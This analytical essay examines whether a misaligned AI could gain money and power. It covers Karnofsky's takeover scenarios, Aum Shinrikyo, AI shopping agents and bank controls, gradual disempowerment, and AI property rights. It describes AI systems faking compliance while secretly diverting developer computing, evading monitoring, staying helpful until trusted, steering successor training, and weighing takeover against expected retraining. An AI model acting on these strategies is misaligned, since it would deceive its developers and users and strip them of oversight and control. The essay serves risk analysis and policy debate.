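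Conventional weapons are no easier to acquire. The US aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion and took nearly eight years from keel laying to commissioning. Money alone would not be enough to get another, because the few shipyards that could build one answer to governments, and it would need a crew of thousands. An AI system trying to match even a medium-sized country's armed forces would need tens of billions of dollars, many years and a state willing to allow it.

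Karnofsky argues that an AI system might not have to match them. It could break into other people's military equipment, or get unsuspecting manufacturers to build robots with hidden weaknesses for it to use later. That would cost little compared with an aircraft carrier, but the system would have to be better at hacking than the defenders, who would have AI systems of their own. Karnofsky thinks the defenders' systems might side with the attackers, which is why he emphasizes coordination so much.

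He also told 80,000 Hours that a biological attack, which features in many takeover stories, would be one of the worst strategies for an early AI system, because it would make everyone angry and alert without putting the system in charge of anything.

### Using what AI systems already have

An AI system that already runs on expensive computers has less to buy. Karnofsky imagines systems that find security holes in their developer's servers and create "fakery", so that they would seem to the staff to be working for the company while using its servers as their headquarters.

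If AI systems diverted 1 per cent of Anthropic's computing, they could use about $400 million worth a year. That is nearly half of what ransomware gangs are known to have collected from victims in 2025, and the systems could get it without a bank account, a front or a cryptocurrency wallet. The main difficulty would be escaping the company's monitoring, which money does little to solve. An engineer might attribute a missing 1 per cent to inefficiency, but probably not a missing 20 per cent.

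The cheapest way for an AI system to take over would be to wait for people to give it control, which would require almost no money. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky says that an AI system's best strategy might be to "do absolutely nothing" except be helpful until people had put it in charge of most things. The system would need patience and some assurance that its successors would share its goals. Karnofsky therefore expects a system worried about replacement to try to influence how developers train the next model, and he thinks people should guard that process most closely.

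### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to bring about the end of the world, had most of what sceptics say an AI system would lack. In 1989 the Tokyo authorities recognised it as a religious corporation, which made it a legal person, gave it tax advantages and made the police wary of investigating it.

The staff of a US Senate subcommittee, who investigated Aum Shinrikyo in 1995, reported that the group was worth more than $1 billion. It claimed tens of thousands of followers, many of them in Russia. Members who joined full-time gave it everything they owned and worked for little or nothing. It also charged high fees for courses and blessings, and ran businesses that included computer shops and noodle restaurants. Its front companies bought equipment and chemicals, and it acquired a Russian military helicopter and a remote sheep station in Australia.

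That figure may be much too high. After Aum went bankrupt in 1996, its victims received about 1.5 billion yen (roughly $15 million), or some 40 per cent of their claims. The group had presumably spent or hidden some of its money, and unwanted property sells for little, but these explanations would have to account for a large difference. Even if the true figure was only a tenth as large, Aum was still far richer than most violent groups.

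Aum Shinrikyo first tried to win power legally. In February 1990 it ran 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament, including its leader, Shoko Asahara, and all of them lost. It then put much more effort into chemical and biological weapons. Its biological attacks failed. Its worst chemical attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but brought Asahara no closer to ruling Japan. Police raided the group's buildings two days later and arrested him in May. In October a court ordered the group's religious corporation dissolved.

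Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), found that secrecy and hierarchy badly hampered the group's work. The leaders kept the work within a small circle of people they trusted, who did not always have the right skills, and much of the knowledge they needed comes only with practice. But Danzig and colleagues also judged that the chemical programme was more capable than the death toll from its attacks suggests.

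Aum is good evidence that wealth and legal status are not enough for a takeover. Unlike the Taliban, it had no army and only a few thousand full-time members, and it faced a stable state.

The case is less reassuring about the financial barriers. In November 1989, a few months after Aum gained legal status, its members murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against it, along with his wife and baby son. The group went on collecting money and buying supplies for more than five years. Banks and company registries did not stop it, and the police moved against it in force only after it had attacked Tokyo. A capable AI system might also avoid some of Aum's technical mistakes, though it would not have thousands of people willing to give it their savings and labour.

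### The practical case against takeover

Sceptics of takeover scenarios can accept that an AI system might get $1 billion and still doubt that it could do much with it. The system would have to turn the money into weapons, factories and followers, each of which takes time. Building complex machines requires specialised parts, repeated testing and workers who have learned from earlier mistakes. There are far more scientists now than seventy years ago, but it isn't clear that science moves any faster, so adding a few hundred thousand artificial scientists might not help as much as Karnofsky expects. The AI system would also have to do all this without anyone noticing.

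An AI system would also have trouble recruiting people to fight for it. Personal presence and a record of victories helped Napoleon and Genghis Khan persuade huge numbers of followers to risk their lives. An AI system that communicated through a screen would start with neither. If it used a charismatic human as its public face, the followers would be loyal to that human. If it gained its own territory, other countries could blockade it and cut it off from trade. Vladimir Putin commands a large army and nuclear weapons, and still has great difficulty imposing his will on Ukraine.

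This is a strong argument against a quick takeover by an AI system of roughly human ability that starts with nothing but money. It is weaker for work that needs only a computer, such as writing software or finding security holes, because no factory has to be built first. People who worry about takeover reply that the cost of making things tends to fall predictably as producers gain experience, and that AI systems could gain experience faster than humans do. As for territory, Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes that many small countries are dangerous enough, or have enough allies, that nobody attacks them. An AI headquarters with similar protection might survive even after people realised what it was.

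Ability can also partly substitute for money. An AI system doesn't have to rent a data centre it can break into, or bribe people who trust it. The more capable the system is, the less sceptics can rely on a lack of money to prevent a takeover.

Whether an AI system would attempt a takeover also depends on how much it values the alternatives. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on peacefully at 60. Trying is then better on average only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. An AI system that could get most of what it wanted by trading and working would need to be very confident of success before it tried, and every practical obstacle on the sceptic's list lowers its confidence.

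But the value of 60 depends on how people treat the system. If it expected its developer to retrain it next month to remove its current goals, carrying on peacefully might be worth only 5, and a 6 per cent chance of success would be enough. Such a system would probably fail, and everyone else would learn of the danger from its failure. It might also do great harm in the attempt, as Aum did.

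## AI agents that spend and manage money for their owners

Karnofsky suggested in a 2025 interview that an AI system's best strategy might be to stay helpful until people had put it in charge of most things. People have started letting AI do some of their shopping. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, personal AI agents that work in the background, browse the web and buy things through accounts their users connect. The money and the purchases belong to the user, so neither agent needs legal personhood or a bank account, and neither faces the barriers that an AI system with its own money would.

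### How many people use them

Meta's Muse agent topped the App Store rankings within ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Many may never have bought anything through Muse, and there seem to be no public figures on how much its users spend.

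OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count for Dots. It opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so many people could now use one. Far fewer can use the payment system OpenAI built for Dots, ChatGPT Wallet, which started in November with US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan.

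### From request to payment

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. The agent finds something to buy and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
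5. The agent pays with the token, and neither it nor the shop sees the real card details.

Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse similarly requires the user to approve each purchase separately, even at a shop where they have already connected an account and saved a card. The user can pay with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which can supply a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a separate system called Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet. Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval.

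A misaligned agent could not empty a bank account through either system without getting the user to approve the payments, which may not be very hard. Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approved 93 per cent of its permission requests, and that Anthropic worries about "approval fatigue". Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who uses an agent to save time has little reason to study every order. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of the problem, and Muse therefore handles lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them.

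The approvals may not last either. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases on their own, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that the brokerage Robinhood has already gone further.

| Arrangement | Who approves each payment or trade | What the agent can use |
|---|---|---|
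| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | The user, with a security check | A substitute card number |
| Muse with Link | The user | A card for that purchase only |
| Outside agents at Robinhood | Nobody, once the customer has connected the agent | Share trading and card purchases |
| Agent with the customer's bank password | Perhaps nobody | Potentially most of what the customer can do online |

### How banks and shops recognise an agent

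The last arrangement in the table worries banks most. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say major US banks have found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a password, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue". Morgan Stanley, which now blocks outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

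Know-your-customer checks don't stop an agent from logging in as its owner, because the bank has identified the right customer but doesn't know whether the customer or an agent is using the account. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted outside agents, and the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks them when they try to log in as a client. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm might see a particular agent try 30 to 50 times in a week. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, though the figure covers only the agents that Schwab recognised.

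Most banks are shifting towards read-only access, which lets an agent look at an account but not move money. Schwab doesn't let AI systems move money, but some of its clients use them to trade, and Wurster says this use is growing.

Card networks prefer to identify AI agents rather than block them. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a secret key, so the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard registers agents and issues tokens tied to them. These systems show which company's agent is paying and on whose behalf, but they can't show whether the agent is pursuing the user's goals.

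Some businesses don't want agents as customers. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets. Fraud-detection software also rejects some legitimate purchases by agents, so OpenAI has published instructions for shops on letting its agents through.

### Who bears a loss

If a thief uses someone's debit card, US law often limits the victim's loss to $50, provided they report it quickly. The limit generally doesn't apply if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made the payment, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. The rule was written for cases like a nephew who borrows a card for petrol and buys a television. An AI agent isn't a person, so it is unclear whether a court would treat it like the nephew. Bramwell (2026) calls the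 legal protections murky in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

Some banks have tried to settle in their terms of service who is liable for what AI agents do with customers' accounts. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks that hold the customer liable. In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

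The companies behind the agents offer some protection. Purchases made with ChatGPT Wallet keep the card's usual protection for disputes, such as those over a defective item. Gear Live (2026) reports that Link covers Muse purchases for loss, damage and price drops, and pays for returns. Free returns would not help someone whose agent booked a non-refundable flight to the wrong city.

It can also be hard to establish whether the agent made a mistake. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to fix this with a signed record of the user's instructions. But if the recorded instruction is "a nice present for my mother, up to $80", the agent still has to decide what counts as nice. Wagman (2026), in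 *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that authorisation to spend is not authorisation to judge, though in practice it is difficult to let an agent spend without letting it use some judgement.

### Buying and investing inside firms

Firms let software make purchasing decisions before personal agents existed. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 of Walmart's suppliers, mostly small ones that its human buyers had no time for. Walmart hoped for deals with 20 per cent of them and got 64 per cent. The deals saved Walmart an average of 1.5 per cent and gave it more time to pay. The chatbot followed a script within limits that Walmart's managers had set, so it had much less discretion than Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco.

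Trading firms have delegated more decisions to software, because a person can't approve thousands of trades a second. Software that trades without approval can lose money very fast. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and other investors had to rescue the firm.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay that MIRI published as its author's personal view, uses investment to explain why firms might let AI make decisions without review. In its example, two firms have equally good AI traders, but one has a team study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The essay concludes that careful firms will lose to careless ones.

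Knight's case shows that careless firms can also lose to careful ones. Which firms do better depends on how often the AI fails and how much the failures cost. If unchecked trading earned an extra $50 million a year but caused a $400 million loss every five years, the firm would do better to keep the team. The essay's argument gets stronger as AI systems become more reliable, and a misaligned AI that wanted more discretion would have a strong reason to be reliable for a while.

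### Control without title

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how relying on AI to manage money could go wrong without a sudden revolt. Training AI systems to achieve what people can measure, such as profit or customer satisfaction, is easier than training them to achieve what people actually want. One of his examples is the difference between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources. He imagines investors who own ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded.

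The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would behave well as long as good behaviour won it more responsibility. If a crisis such as a war or a major cyberattack came when people could no longer manage without these systems, many of them might stop behaving well at the same time.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the slower half of this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need audiences and actors. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, the argument runs roughly as follows:

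1. Firms and governments that use AI outcompete those that don't, so people's labour matters less.
2. Institutions then have less reason to respond to what people want.
3. Losses in one area weaken people in the others, for example when AI-run firms use their money to influence politics.
4. People who want to reverse this have less power to do so than they had at the start.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes often gives its citizens less attention. In this scenario, no AI system has to hide its intentions, and each might do just what its user asked.

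Even without AI, people can have little control over what they own. Millions of Americans save through index funds run by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The savers are entitled to the gains, but the fund managers usually vote the shares. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that these three managers cast about a quarter of the votes at large US companies. Savers could move their money elsewhere, but most don't know how their fund voted.

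### What critics say

In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research doubted that this kind of failure would happen if developers could make AI systems do what their users intend at little extra cost. An owner with such an AI could ask it whether she was losing control and what to do about it. Greenblatt is more worried that a few humans would use AI to seize power.

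This objection is strong when it concerns one owner's money, but weaker for problems that no owner can solve alone. If every firm would prefer slower automation but each loses customers by slowing down, an honest adviser can only tell the owner to keep going or to lobby for a law. Good AI advice might make people better at agreeing on such laws, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it would.

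Others point out that people may remain rich even if nobody needs their work, since those who own shares in AI companies would still receive the profits. That depends on courts and governments continuing to protect owners who contribute nothing else. They have often protected idle heirs, but those heirs usually had friends in government. People without shares would need some other source of income.

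It is also hard to say when delegation becomes disempowerment. Passengers benefit from giving a pilot complete control of the plane, but they chose the destination and can refuse to fly with that airline again.

### How this differs from an AI hoarding wealth

The sceptic's argument is about an AI system that accumulates wealth for itself, which would need a wallet, a front or a company. Gradual integration involves many AI systems and many owners. The money stays in the owners' names throughout, so the AI systems would own nothing and banks would find nothing to report.

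The sums could still be large. If 10 million people each let an agent choose $100 of their shopping a week, agents would direct $52 billion a year, not far below the estimated takings of the world's organised scam syndicates. A misaligned AI could not just keep this money, because owners expect to receive the groceries they pay for, but it might steer some orders to sellers it preferred. If every agent ran on the same model and diverted 1 per cent of the spending to one preferred seller, that seller would receive $520 million a year. Each shopper would have $1 a week diverted without knowing it. Anyone who checked the agent company's records for this pattern would find it.

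This route is also slower and less certain than theft. An agent that buys groceries can't use the money to rent a data centre, and agents for different owners may not share a goal. The danger is greater in a company where an AI system already chooses suppliers, contractors and computing power.

### What owners could take back

Owners can currently revoke nearly all the access they give an agent. Muse has an activity log, and its users can withdraw permissions, take over the browser or stop a task. A bank customer can shut an agent out by changing the account password. Owners don't need a court order for any of this, because the agent has no right to the money.

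Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already bought or signed. An owner also has to notice that something is wrong, and she may get most of her information from the agent. She then needs someone who can take over the work. A family could go back to doing its own shopping in an afternoon, but a firm that had dismissed its purchasing staff would need months to replace them.

*Takeover Not Required* predicts that the losses from switching AI off will grow until people are unwilling to accept them. For example, if a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, switching the AI off means letting 100 more people die each week. The essay also describes how, after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so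 President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead.

These examples show that a general shutdown would be extremely difficult, but an owner who distrusts one AI system can often switch to another. The hospital could keep saving 200 patients with a different developer's model. Switching helps much less if the other model has the same fault, or if one developer's model is far better than the rest.

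### Whether AI systems should own property

So far the owners hold all the legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems had some too, namely the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Their reasoning comes from game theory. Suppose an AI system with its own goals and the humans around it can each leave the other alone or attack, where a human attack means shutting the system down or retraining it. With made-up numbers, the AI's results might look like this:

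| | Humans leave it alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 3 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking. If the humans face the same payoffs, they should attack too, and each side gets 1 when both could have had 3.

If the AI can work for pay, keep the money and enforce its contracts, and years of trade add 4 to each side's value of peace, then peace is worth 7 and a successful attack only 5, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the better response to someone who is about to attack, so peace also requires each side to trust the other not to attack.

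The argument holds only if the AI wants things that money can buy, it expects people to keep respecting its rights, and people keep producing something it wants. If AI systems learned to do nearly everything more cheaply, trade might add only 1, making peace worth 4 and an attack worth 5. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, just as a busy surgeon gains by hiring a gardener who gardens worse than she does. That is true, but the gardener's wage may still be too low to cover his food.

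Opponents of AI ownership worry about what AI systems would do with their property. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian in December 2025 that giving advanced AI systems rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. An AI system also has no children to support and could reinvest almost everything it earned. If AI systems owned a thousandth of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 5 per cent, they would own half of the total after about 52 years. At 50 per cent a year, it would take about 19 years.

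For this to happen, the wealth of AI systems would have to keep growing much faster than that of human owners who can use the same technology, and governments would have to refrain from taxing or limiting it. Legal rights would also have to give the systems power they could not get otherwise. Supporters of AI property rights say this last condition rarely holds, because an AI strong enough to overpower governments would not need legal rights to property. This argument leaves out AI systems that are far too weak to defy a government but could still get rich under its protection, as many people have.

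A smaller benefit of letting AI systems own property would be that it could be used to compensate people they harm. Milei makes this point about AI-run companies, and Scherer (2016), in *Op-Ed*, made it about AI systems that own assets themselves, though he expected many people to feel uneasy about such ownership. State bans on AI personhood currently prevent it where they apply, and the bills in Delaware and Argentina would give the assets to a company instead.

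*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an AI system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control. The humans could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. Brensing says a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development.

An owner's power to confiscate an AI agent's property protects the owner, but it also weakens the agent's incentive to avoid conflict. The law professor Wulf Kaal has studied a similar problem with reputation, which an agent could lose even if it owned nothing. In his abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), he argues that an agent with a good record may do better to accept a temporary pause than to resist it, provided it can keep the record and resume later. This incentive weakens, and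 can even reverse, if the pause might be indefinite. It also weakens as the risk of someone wrongly destroying the record grows, and it can disappear if that risk is high enough. An agent that thought its owners might confiscate its property at any time would likewise have less reason to cooperate with them, and some reason to spend the money first.
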